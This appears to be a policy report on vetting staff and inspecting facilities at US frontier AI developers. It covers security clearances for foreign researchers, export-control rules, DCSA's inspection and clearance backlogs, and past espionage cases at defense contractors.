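Only US citizens can apply for a clearance, so a permanent resident who has worked in California for 20 years is ineligible. A researcher from Shanghai who has become a US citizen can apply, though investigators will consider foreign ties. A developer also could not clear all its American researchers as a precaution, because the rule forbids contractors to build up "a cache of cleared employees".

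### What the talent figures count

No public source shows how many researchers at the frontier developers are foreign citizens. Most available figures classify people by where they were born or studied, so they include many who have since become US citizens.

The most current figures are in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. They found that 57 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 13 percent in the United States. Among those working in the United States, the share with Chinese degrees had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the 2022 share at 38 percent, which implies about 42 percent in 2025.

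Advocates of open recruitment often cite an older estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research center, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The estimate appears to come from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which describes the top researchers as of September 2022. About 74 percent of them had held university posts while publishing over the previous decade, and most were late in their careers or retired, so they may not resemble the staff of a frontier developer in 2026.

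The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people who were not US citizens earned nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates at American universities. Some leave the country or never work for a developer, but the group is a large part of the pool from which developers hire.

Evidence from individual companies is patchier. When Meta announced its superintelligence lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports that the government approved H-1B visas, which are for skilled temporary workers, for 219 people at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That number covers every kind of job and excludes permanent residents and people on other visas.

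### How export law treats foreign employees

Export law offers a way to restrict foreign employees without excluding them all. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. Permanent residents are not considered foreign persons under this rule, so the long-time California resident who could not get a clearance could see controlled technology without an export license.

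Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have been subject to this rule for decades. To comply, they use technology control plans much like the ones DCSA requires of foreign-owned contractors. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, proposes that every frontier developer with foreign staff in sensitive roles adopt such a plan. It appeared just after the Commerce Department lifted a license requirement that had led Anthropic to cut its foreign employees off from two models. The article also cites a report by The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether, until the industry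 objected.

A traditional plan has to change for AI, because a model can produce controlled information that no one has stored in a file. An earlier Just Security article gives as examples code for a missile guidance system and designs for an advanced radar component. A foreign researcher testing an unreleased model, which usually has fewer restrictions than the public version, might receive such information by accident.

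Khawam and Schnabel therefore want developers to log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce, whereas another company would log who opened which file. The logs would deter misuse and help the company find and report violations. They would be less useful against a researcher who learned a training method in a meeting and remembered it.

According to Lawfare, the export regulations define "technology" broadly enough that they arguably cover a model's outputs, but it is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. A developer therefore has stronger legal grounds for controlling the outputs a foreign employee might get from a model than for barring that employee from using it.

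### Vetting by level of access

Under Khawam and Schnabel's plan, the amount of vetting would depend on how much damage an employee could do.

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most ordinary work | Check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted parties |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber abilities | Review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
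| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, assessment under the government's clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

The "substantive contacts" test comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons and military data. It covers regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Under that part of ITAR, nationality alone does not rule a person out.

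When vetting the few people who could move model weights, the company would consider foreign influence, divided loyalties and money troubles. These factors come from the guidelines the government uses for contractors' clearances, so the scrutiny would be close to a clearance investigation without the citizenship requirement. But a company cannot search intelligence files, and it may have no way to check what a candidate says about life abroad.

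NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, could help with that, since it lets agencies assist willing companies with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that officials keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

### Three legal obstacles

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate or employee. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation in writing, get the person's written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report.

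Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, objects to that last requirement. His *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) argued that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy who read one could learn what had given them away.

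Khawam and Schnabel propose that Congress override such state requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, or that the government do the delicate part of the vetting itself. Either change would prevent innocent people from correcting mistakes in reports about them, because they could not see the reports. Khawam and Schnabel do not propose giving researchers who lose access on an official's secret advice anything equivalent to the hearing a contractor employee gets.

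Government vetting would also give officials another way to pressure a company. Anthropic has warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman. A developer in a dispute with the administration might wonder whether security was the real reason for an unfavorable recommendation.

The other two obstacles come from export law and affect Chinese citizens most. Companies can release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers China. A developer must apply for a separate license for each Chinese employee and submit the employee's resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee cannot do the controlled work until the license arrives.

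The government's policy under ITAR is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A developer cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain military data, so even a careful plan might not prevent a violation. Khawam and Schnabel would keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, such as some tests of biological or nuclear knowledge, but let them use models for other research. They would judge people mainly by conduct, but would still use nationality to restrict some of the most sensitive work.

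### The case for counting nationality

Supporters of stricter rules argue that a foreign government has more power over its own citizens than over other people. It can question them when they visit home, or threaten their relatives. An employee with a clean record when hired could face such pressure years later, and a background check would not have predicted it.

At least one serious theft supports this concern. Lyons told senators in April 2026 that a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China had gone on to build a company with the technology (Macias, 2026). The engineer appears to be Linwei Ding, whom federal agents arrested in 2024. One case cannot show how common such thefts are, and this one does not show that Ding acted under pressure.

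The substantive contacts test would probably be poor at identifying future thieves. Continuing contact and regular travel, such as a Chinese researcher's weekly calls home and yearly visits, are common among researchers who have never stolen anything. Someone would have to judge what those ties mean. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told the Marine Corps Times that automated vetting tools can find patterns in large datasets, but that human analysts must assess context and intent.

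The government has often judged badly. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud, then dropped nearly all the charges, according to the same newspaper. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. A supporter of strict rules could conclude that individual screening is too unreliable for the most sensitive jobs. But the failed cases also give reason to doubt that suspecting people because of their nationality catches many spies.

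The survey figure comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which also has the best evidence on how many researchers leave. They traced 100 leading researchers who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

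This shows where people worked but not whether they kept their employers' secrets. The ten who went to China also had unusual influence. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Nothing suggests that Yang stole anything. Vetting for espionage would not stop a researcher from taking years of legitimate expertise to a rival country.

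### A citizens-only core team

How much a citizens-only rule would hurt a developer depends mostly on who belongs to its core team. Suppose the hypothetical developer Larkfield has 500 research staff, 200 of them foreign citizens. Thirty people can copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards, and ten of them are foreign citizens.

If the rule covered only the 30, Larkfield could move ten people to other research and train replacements, leaving no foreign citizens in the jobs where an insider could most easily steal a whole model. The Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, also employ foreign researchers, although that worries some members of Congress. *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, February 2025) examined the dangers.

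Even this narrow rule would leave 20 Americans who might be bribed or blackmailed, and some could have family abroad. Nevo proposes technical controls that prevent anyone from altering the weights alone. If extended to copying the weights, these controls would guard against any of the 30 acting alone. The citizenship rule would then add less, though it would still make it harder for a foreign service to recruit two insiders at once.

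Arnold's plan to make training methods state secrets could extend the rule to most of the 500. Larkfield might then lose 200 researchers, or keep them only for work that revealed nothing important about its best models. The plan would protect knowledge that securing the weights cannot, but it would do Larkfield great harm. Many of the excluded researchers would also have good alternatives. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 69 percent of the Chinese-educated researchers in its 2025 sample worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022.

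Excluding foreign researchers could help the countries the rule was meant to guard against. The Federation of American Scientists argued that a scientist denied a federal research grant on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere. Larkfield's problem would be worse, because its 200 researchers would already know how its current models work. A rule that applied only to new hires would avoid sending them all to competitors at once, but foreign citizens would still have access to the methods for years.

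## Inspection, vetting and clearance delays

If the government decided to vet AI developers' staff and inspect their sites, DCSA would be the obvious choice, because it already does both for cleared contractors. But it spends most of its money on vetting people. That work has cost about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year, while overseeing companies cost $163 million in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's April 2026 audit.

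### Few inspectors for many sites

In fiscal 2025 DCSA had 329 field staff to oversee more than 12,500 cleared facilities, or about 38 each. A central office handles about 5,000 of the simplest sites, which leaves about 23 for each field employee. But the 329 include managers and computer specialists, so the industrial security representatives, who lead inspections, must each cover more than 23 on average. DCSA has called the ratio untenable.

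The central office oversees sites that hold no classified material or classified computer systems and have no foreign influence to manage. In June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's field staff, and all 12 criticized the office, partly because it had too few people. If a frontier developer's employees did all their classified work on government premises, the central office might oversee the developer. The building where it trained its commercial models could then get the lightest oversight DCSA offers.

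Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review of each facility every 12 or 18 months. DCSA completed 3,618 reviews in fiscal 2023, 4,692 in 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, a facility would wait an average of 2.7 years between reviews. In its summary of the audit, GAO said the agency does less than 40 percent of the inspections it is required to do.

In 2023 DCSA told the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security that it had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry, and offered three options for expansion. The largest would have added 436 people, including 230 industrial security representatives and 164 computer specialists, to a field workforce of 294. By September 2025 the under secretary's office had adopted none of the options. Its officials told GAO that the request lacked data and did not tie the new positions closely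 enough to policy requirements. DCSA did gain 76 industrial security staff in fiscal 2025, but 42 of them went to headquarters.

The department has since considered reviewing facilities less often, or giving more of the work to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Less frequent reviews would improve DCSA's completion rate even if it did no more inspections. *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, a K4i blog post on the audit, reports that the department promised GAO a plan to address the shortage by December 31, 2026.

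### How a security review works

To decide which sites to visit first, DCSA uses a software tool called Safeguard that gives each facility a risk score based on 17 indicators. Field office chiefs set the schedule. Sites with technology that foreign adversaries want get priority, so a frontier developer would probably see inspectors more often than the average contractor.

The industrial security representative then checks, in person or remotely, whether the company is following the NISPOM rule. A computer specialist examines any classified systems. At the end they rate how well the company protects classified information, on a scale from unsatisfactory to superior. The rating affects how long the company has to fix the problems they found, and it can lose its clearance over a serious weakness.

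In September 2025, DCSA's records showed 1,032 open vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information. About 42 percent concerned procedures or training, and 11 percent concerned the security of computer systems. Seventy-eight percent had been open for 90 days or less.

DCSA also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025, and it had closed 576 of them by the end of the year. A security violation is a failure that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of secrets. Most were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, and contractors reported most of the violations themselves. DCSA publishes no annual report on trends, so outsiders can't easily tell whether companies' ratings are getting better or worse.

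The true number of weaknesses is almost certainly higher, because DCSA visits so few sites. Its officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. A long gap between reviews could matter more at an AI developer than at a shipyard, because the developer might rebuild its training systems and replace its best model several times in that period.

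### Vetting a person, step by step

The process begins when an employer decides that an employee needs access to classified information. The employee fills in a detailed questionnaire and provides fingerprints. The government has used the same three forms for more than 30 years and is replacing them with one, but as of spring 2026 it had collected only a little over 300 of the new forms. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. Investigators send back about 3 percent of submissions, for reasons such as missing fingerprints, and a rejection takes an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

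DCSA then conducts the investigation, checking records and interviewing people. Investigations for Top Secret (Tier 5) are more thorough than those for Secret (Tier 3). DCSA conducts around 2 million background investigations of all kinds each year, 95 percent of the government's total, according to *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Czyz, 2026).

An adjudicator then decides whether the person is eligible under the national clearance guidelines. About 98 percent of decisions are favorable, according to ISOO's minutes of the March 2026 advisory committee meeting. The Pentagon office that runs clearance hearings reviews the written statement of reasons for any proposed denial or revocation. In the year before the meeting, it reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

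Some people can start work before the final decision on their clearance. DCSA can grant an interim clearance based on early checks, and ClearanceJobs reported that the agency planned to grant more interim Secret clearances through automated rules. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the share of workers across the government who begin their jobs after a preliminary check at about 80 percent. But only about half of agencies supplied data, and workers who start a job do not necessarily have access to classified information.

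DCSA is also trying out AI in the process. An official said the agency wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

### What the automated checks catch and miss

Continuous vetting checks clearance holders against sources such as criminal and financial records and alerts officials to anything new. It has replaced reinvestigations every several years, which DCSA ended in June 2026 with a few exceptions. ClearanceJobs reported in September that about 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total in DCSA's main program. DCSA is also enrolling contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new criminal records linked to fingerprints already on file.

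The checks find things that nobody had reported, but they also create a lot of work. According to Czyz, the number of alerts that officials had to review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Some alerts require further investigation, and the number waiting for one rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

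At the September 2026 meeting of the advisory committee, contractors complained that they had no reliable estimate of how long it would take to resolve an alert. An employee with an unresolved alert may be unable to move to a new contract. DCSA said it would develop better figures and was gathering more information on how officials manage and resolve alerts (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

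Automated checks can find only what someone has recorded. An arrest or an unpaid debt may trigger an alert, but a researcher who lends a password to a foreign contact leaves no trace in court or bank records. The published figures count alerts, so they don't show how many people with something serious to hide never triggered one. The underlying data are also poor. GAO examined records from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and found 86 percent of the continuous vetting data inaccurate or incomplete.

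A developer's own logs of who copied files or queried an unreleased model would probably give earlier warning of a threat to model weights than DCSA's automated checks, which do not cover those logs.

### How long a clearance takes

The table shows how long contractors' employees have waited for a first clearance. The 2019 and 2020 figures come from ExecutiveGov, and the late 2025 figures from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

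| Period | Secret | Top Secret | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 163 days | 305 days | Average, basis unclear |
| Third quarter of 2020 | 89 days | 135 days | Most cases |
| October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | Fastest 90 percent |
| Reported in September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All cases |

The last two rows are not directly comparable because DCSA began including the slowest tenth of cases in 2026. This makes the reported waits longer but more accurate. GAO had found that much of the data the government reported from 2020 to 2024 understated waiting times. In its sample from seven agencies, 86 percent of the timeliness data was inaccurate or incomplete.

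Investigations have become much faster. By the end of March 2026, DCSA was completing the fastest 90 percent of investigations in an average of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret, its best performance in over a decade, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). But this sent many more finished investigations to the adjudicators, who in March had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases, a DCSA official told the advisory committee. By September, the average Top Secret case spent 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication, ClearanceJobs reported.

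The backlog of investigations has shrunk as well, though it is growing again. The current reform began in 2018 and first focused on reducing an older backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). In the council's recent quarterly series, pending cases peaked at 259,000 in the summer of 2024, fell to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 that spring. The council's supplementary figures give a spring total of more than 152,000, with no explanation of the difference. Both documents attribute the rise partly to continuous vetting alerts.

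There is less evidence on how long clearances take for companies. No average time for a facility clearance has been published, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers. ISI Defense's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* puts the average at 120 to 180 days or more, but ISI sells help with the process, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. For companies with foreign owners, the best figure is still MITRE's average of about 40 weeks for the ownership review. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months.

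DCSA (2026) set far more ambitious targets in a strategic plan published in June. It wants to vet 90 percent of companies, including any foreign ownership, within 14 days and the rest within 30. It aims to impose any limits on a foreign owner in an average of 45 days after that. The 14 days start when DCSA receives the company's package. ISI claims that DCSA returns most packages for errors before properly reviewing them, so a company could wait months even if DCSA met its target, depending on how the agency counts returned packages.

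### The replacement for the vetting computer system

Faster vetting depends on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that is seven years late. In 2015 hackers stole sensitive information from the Office of Personnel Management, including vetting files on more than 22 million people. The Defense Department began building NBIS in 2016 to replace the office's vetting systems and planned to finish it in 2019.

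After missing several deadlines, DCSA paused the project in early 2024. It now plans to modernize the old systems' code and move their data to the cloud instead of building everything from scratch. Through fiscal 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion, about $1.1 billion to develop NBIS and $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

GAO's February 2026 testimony reported more progress on cost than on timing. Czyz told the subcommittee that the new cost estimate was reliable, which GAO had not been able to conclude in 2023, but that the schedule was unreliable. DCSA had not identified the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date or analyzed the risk of delay for the project as a whole. Its officials argued that these methods did not suit software developed in small steps with frequent changes. GAO disagreed, and the project's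 record supports its caution. In the reform plan's January 2026 update, the government postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones related to NBIS from the dates set nine months earlier.

DCSA aims to complete NBIS by the end of fiscal 2027. Until then, continuous vetting runs on older systems. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the NBIS delays had disrupted their use of continuous vetting.

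DCSA uses a separate system to oversee companies. Industry representatives told GAO that this system is often unavailable, that DCSA can take a year to approve a reported change, and that a company can submit only one change at a time. A frontier developer that took on new investors, appointed a director and opened an office in the same few months would have to submit those changes one after another. DCSA is spending about $163 million on a replacement. It told GAO that the last part would arrive in fiscal 2028, but in its June 2026 plan it promises the whole system by the end of fiscal 2027.

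The 2015 theft also bears on whether to vet AI researchers this way at all. The vetting files would describe the debts, foreign relatives and past mistakes of people with access to frontier models. A foreign intelligence service that stole the files would know whom to approach and how.

### A rough estimate of the extra work

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, has 4,000 staff, and a quarter of them (1,000 people) need Top Secret vetting because they can reach the weights, the training systems or the most important research. Five developers of the same size would produce 5,000 cases, or 20,000 if the government required vetting for every employee. The cost in the table uses DCSA's price of $6,240 for a Top Secret investigation and decision, as quoted in Jones's *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*.

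| Comparison | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA's 2 million investigations a year | 0.05 percent | 0.25 percent | 1 percent |
| 121,000 pending investigations | 0.8 percent | 4 percent | 17 percent |
| 3,000 Top Secret cases in the March 2026 adjudication backlog | One-third | 1.7 times | 6.7 times |
| Total price | $6.2 million | $31 million | $125 million |

Based on these numbers, DCSA could handle the investigations for all five developers if the rule covered only sensitive jobs. The adjudicators are the more likely bottleneck. If 5,000 cases reached them at once, the Top Secret backlog would rise from 3,000 to 8,000, and defense contractors would wait longer too. Spreading the applications over a year or two would avoid most of that. Vetting every employee would be much harder and would add many people who never work directly with a model.

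The estimate assumes that every case is ordinary. Many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad, or have family there, and their investigations would probably take longer than average. The estimate also does not account for the 200 Larkfield researchers who are foreign citizens and cannot apply. It is also unclear who would pay for the investigations. Today the agency that orders an investigation pays for it, but a developer with no government contract would have no such agency.

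The wait for a clearance is a bigger problem than the volume of applications. At the average of 243 days, an engineer who applied in June 2026, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, would get a decision around February 2027, when the company would probably have moved on to a newer model. A developer could start new recruits on less sensitive work while they wait. For existing staff, the government would have to choose between letting them keep their access for eight months without a decision and halting much of the company's research. It would almost certainly let them keep it, perhaps after a quick preliminary check, so the new regime would add little protection against current insiders during that time.

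Inspections would add fewer cases, but each would take more work. If each of the five developers had ten sites, DCSA would gain 50 facilities, an increase of 0.4 percent. If it reviewed all of them every year, and each review took ten times the average effort because the systems were large and unfamiliar, the added work would equal 500 ordinary reviews, or 11 percent of the 2025 total. DCSA already misses most of its required inspections, so it could absorb this work only by hiring more people or visiting other contractors less.

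### Whether the inspectors would understand AI systems

More funding alone would not give DCSA the skills to judge how well a developer protects its models. MITRE's interviewees said that many DCSA field representatives did not understand the technology they oversaw. In one case, DCSA told a space company to build separate launchpads for commercial and government payloads, out of concern that commercial launches might get priority. The company replied that nobody would build two identical pads to launch the same rocket.

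These complaints come from companies that DCSA regulates, and some may have disliked the answers they got. But DCSA's advice also varied by region, which is harder to explain as resentment. According to the companies, some officials required a full new authorization when a contractor upgraded a computer's operating system, while others accepted a scan and a plan to fix any problems. Some auditors wanted training certificates printed and filed in binders.

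DCSA takes an average of 64 days to authorize a classified system, according to ISOO. That is within its 90-day limit and reasonable for a system that stays the same for years, but an AI developer changes its software constantly. If DCSA applied the same process to a training cluster, and some regions required a new authorization after each major upgrade, the developer would spend much of the year waiting.

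DCSA's specialists already check whether systems encrypt stored data and give users only the access they need, and both also matter for protecting model weights. They would have less experience with questions specific to AI, such as whether an outsider could copy a model's abilities by querying it many times, or whether someone had tampered with the training data to plant a hidden flaw.

MITRE advised DCSA to borrow technical experts from elsewhere in the Defense Department rather than build its own corps. That would be quicker than training several hundred field staff, though other agencies would also want the few people who understand both frontier models and espionage. Nevo's plan for Security Level 5 avoids the problem by having DCSA only screen staff, which is much closer to what the agency does well, while other agencies test the AI systems.

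## Espionage and theft at cleared contractors

Losses at defense contractors test the program more directly than clearance times or inspection rates do, because DCSA could clear every applicant promptly, inspect every site once a year and still miss a spy. Six cases of different kinds are documented well enough to learn from. Insiders took the material in four cases, and hackers took it in the fifth. In the sixth, a supplier allegedly sent military designs to China.

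### Engineers at Boeing and Power Paragon

Dongfan Chung, a stress analyst on the space shuttle, acted as an agent of China for more than three decades while he worked at Rockwell and Boeing, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2012). In the 1980s Chinese aviation officials gave him lists of technical questions. He sent design manuals in response, some from Rockwell's B-1 bomber division, as Judge Graber recounted in *United States v. Chung* (2011).

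In 2002, just before a trip to China, Chung downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database. He used correction fluid to hide user names, dates and other details on more than a third of them. Federal agents searched his home in 2006 and found more than 300,000 pages of company documents, most of them in binders in a storage area beneath the house.

Agents, not Boeing, caught Chung through their investigation of Chi Mak, an engineer at another contractor. They found Chung's contact details in Mak's address books and later found a 1987 letter in which a Chinese official advised Chung to pass information through Mak.

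Boeing did not let engineers keep work documents at home permanently, reserved the right to search their bags and cars, and had Chung sign a confidentiality agreement. The court considered these measures reasonable enough for the documents to count as trade secrets, but stopping a spy takes much more. According to Scientific American's *Former Boeing engineer convicted of handing over trade secrets on the shuttle*, Chung also had papers on the Delta IV rocket and the C-17 cargo plane, although the indictment said he had worked on neither. If those papers had been classified, the NISPOM rule would have required him to have a need to know, but Boeing evidently did not enforce anything as strict for them.

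The amount Chung gave to China is less certain than the amount he kept. The court had no direct evidence that he delivered any of the downloaded specifications during a December 2003 trip.

Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon, which made electrical systems for Navy ships and submarines. In October 2005 agents arrested his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport before they could board a flight to Hong Kong, and seized a CD from their luggage. Judge Smith wrote in *United States v. Mak* (2012) that three encrypted files on the CD contained export-controlled naval technology. One described an electric drive meant to make submarines harder to hear. Mak was sentenced to 293 months in prison.

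A strict need-to-know rule could not have kept those papers from Mak, because he had written them. The export charges did not depend on whether the papers were classified. The prosecution had to prove that they contained controlled technical data that was not already public, and that Mak had deliberately tried to export it without a license. The arrests came 18 years after the letter that described him as a safe channel to China.

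### A contractor inside the NSA

Edward Snowden's case is different because the secrets were clearly classified. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) accused him of stealing 1.5 million classified documents from the NSA, where he worked as a contractor. Snowden and his lawyer said the committee's full report was riddled with falsehoods.

By the committee's account, summarized in Morning Consult's *Declassified Snowden Report Says Stolen Documents Endangered Americans* (2016), Snowden began downloading files from NSA networks shortly after he moved to Hawaii. In March 2013 he took a job there with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton that gave him access to more documents. Two months later he told his supervisor that he needed medical treatment on the US mainland, took two weeks of unpaid leave and went to Hong Kong. The supervisor started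 looking for him when the leave ended. Two days after that, the Guardian journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first disclosure.

Several ordinary controls were missing. emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016), a national security blog's hostile reading of the House Intelligence Committee's report, picked out two gaps that it thought the NSA had played down. Snowden's computer had a usable CD drive and USB port, and he could download data without a second person present, which the NSA later began to require. The blog accepted the committee's complaint that Snowden had inflated his résumé, but asked why nobody at the NSA had checked it.

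These weaknesses were in the NSA's own systems, so a DCSA inspection of Booz Allen's offices would probably not have found them. The program had helped a contractor employee get access to government secrets, and the NSA then failed to limit what he could copy.

### The manager who sold hacking tools

The most recent insider case is also the most similar to a theft of model weights. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. Between April 2022 and August 2025, he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which are pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in other software. He sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced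 to 87 Months*.

Williams signed contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, some of it for follow-on support, and received $1.3 million. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) put the value of the stolen trade secrets at $35 million. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the theft. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury has since sanctioned the broker.

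Trenchant meant to sell the tools only to the US government and select allies. But Williams was charged with stealing trade secrets, and the Justice Department's account of his sentencing does not describe the tools as classified. As an Australian, he could not normally have held a US personnel clearance, so it is unclear how much of the program's vetting applied to him. His rank made him harder to guard against, a problem SpaceX's security staff also had, because the people best placed to notice a manager's odd behavior may depend on that manager for their jobs.

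### Hackers on Boeing's network

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, ran a small company specializing in aircraft cable harnesses. He knew the industry well enough to tell two Chinese military hackers what was worth stealing. The conspiracy lasted from October 2008 to March 2014, and its targets included Boeing computers in Orange County, California, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*.

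The hackers emailed Su lists of the files they could reach, and Su marked the ones he wanted. He returned one list, 1,467 pages long, with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow. After the hackers copied the material, he translated some of it and helped write reports on its value for the Chinese military. The Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes the selection process.

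Estimates of the number of C-17 files stolen range from 85,000, according to one of the hackers, to more than 630,000, according to *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, an account by Kidwell, a historian at the Air Force's investigative service. The group also obtained an F-35 flight test plan that had taken Lockheed Martin nearly 60,000 hours of work. According to Security Affairs, the hackers told their superiors that Boeing's network had 18 domains, 10,000 computers and "huge quantities" of defensive equipment, and that they had found the C-17 files only through slow, painstaking work.

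The FBI agent who wrote the criminal complaint had no proof that the stolen files were classified. Kidwell says that much of the information was not classified, sensitive or even export-controlled. Taken together, though, the information allowed China to reverse engineer many aircraft components and save time and money on research and testing. Few of the files would have justified a safe or an isolated network on their own, and officials who judge documents one at a time could easily miss the value of the collection.

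### Suppliers

Large contractors share designs with many smaller firms, each of which is another place to steal from. One of the files Su received, a training presentation about the missile launcher inside the F-22 fighter, belonged to EDO, the company that made the launcher. Prosecutors acknowledged that they did not always know which company's computers a stolen file had come from, especially when several companies had worked on the same project.

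Suppliers can also leak technical data. Vibgyor Optical Systems claimed to make military optical parts in the United States. In an indictment, federal prosecutors accused it of instead sending the technical data and samples to manufacturers in China, importing the finished parts, and selling them to customers that included major defense contractors. The alleged scheme ran from November 2006 to March 2014, according to the Department of Justice.

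The indictment describes an alleged leak that required neither a recruited spy nor a break-in. The charges concerned export controls and fraud, and a facility clearance would have been irrelevant if the parts involved no classified information. The defense acquisition rule proposed in May 2026 would require larger suppliers of this kind to disclose their foreign contracts, but a firm willing to deceive its customers about where it made their parts might also lie in its disclosures.

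### How much of the loss the program was meant to prevent

The table compares the legal status of what was taken with the controls that mattered most in each case.

| Case | Material | Status | Control that failed or did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung | Shuttle, rocket and aircraft documents | Charged as trade secrets | Boeing's limits on who could hold documents and take them home |
| Mak | Papers on naval drives and power switches | Export-controlled | Export licensing, which an author could evade with a CD |
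| Snowden | NSA documents | Classified | The NSA's controls on copying |
| Williams | Hacking tools | Charged as trade secrets | The company's checks on a senior manager |
| Su Bin | Files on military aircraft | Much of it unclassified, some export-controlled | Defenses of ordinary company networks |
| Vibgyor (alleged) | Designs for military optics | Export-controlled | Export licensing, and customers' checks on a supplier |

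The known loss clearly came from classified systems in only one of the six cases. The program's strictest requirements, such as approved storage and authorized computers, did not protect most of the material in the other five, so a company could have followed every rule for its classified work and still suffered most of these thefts.

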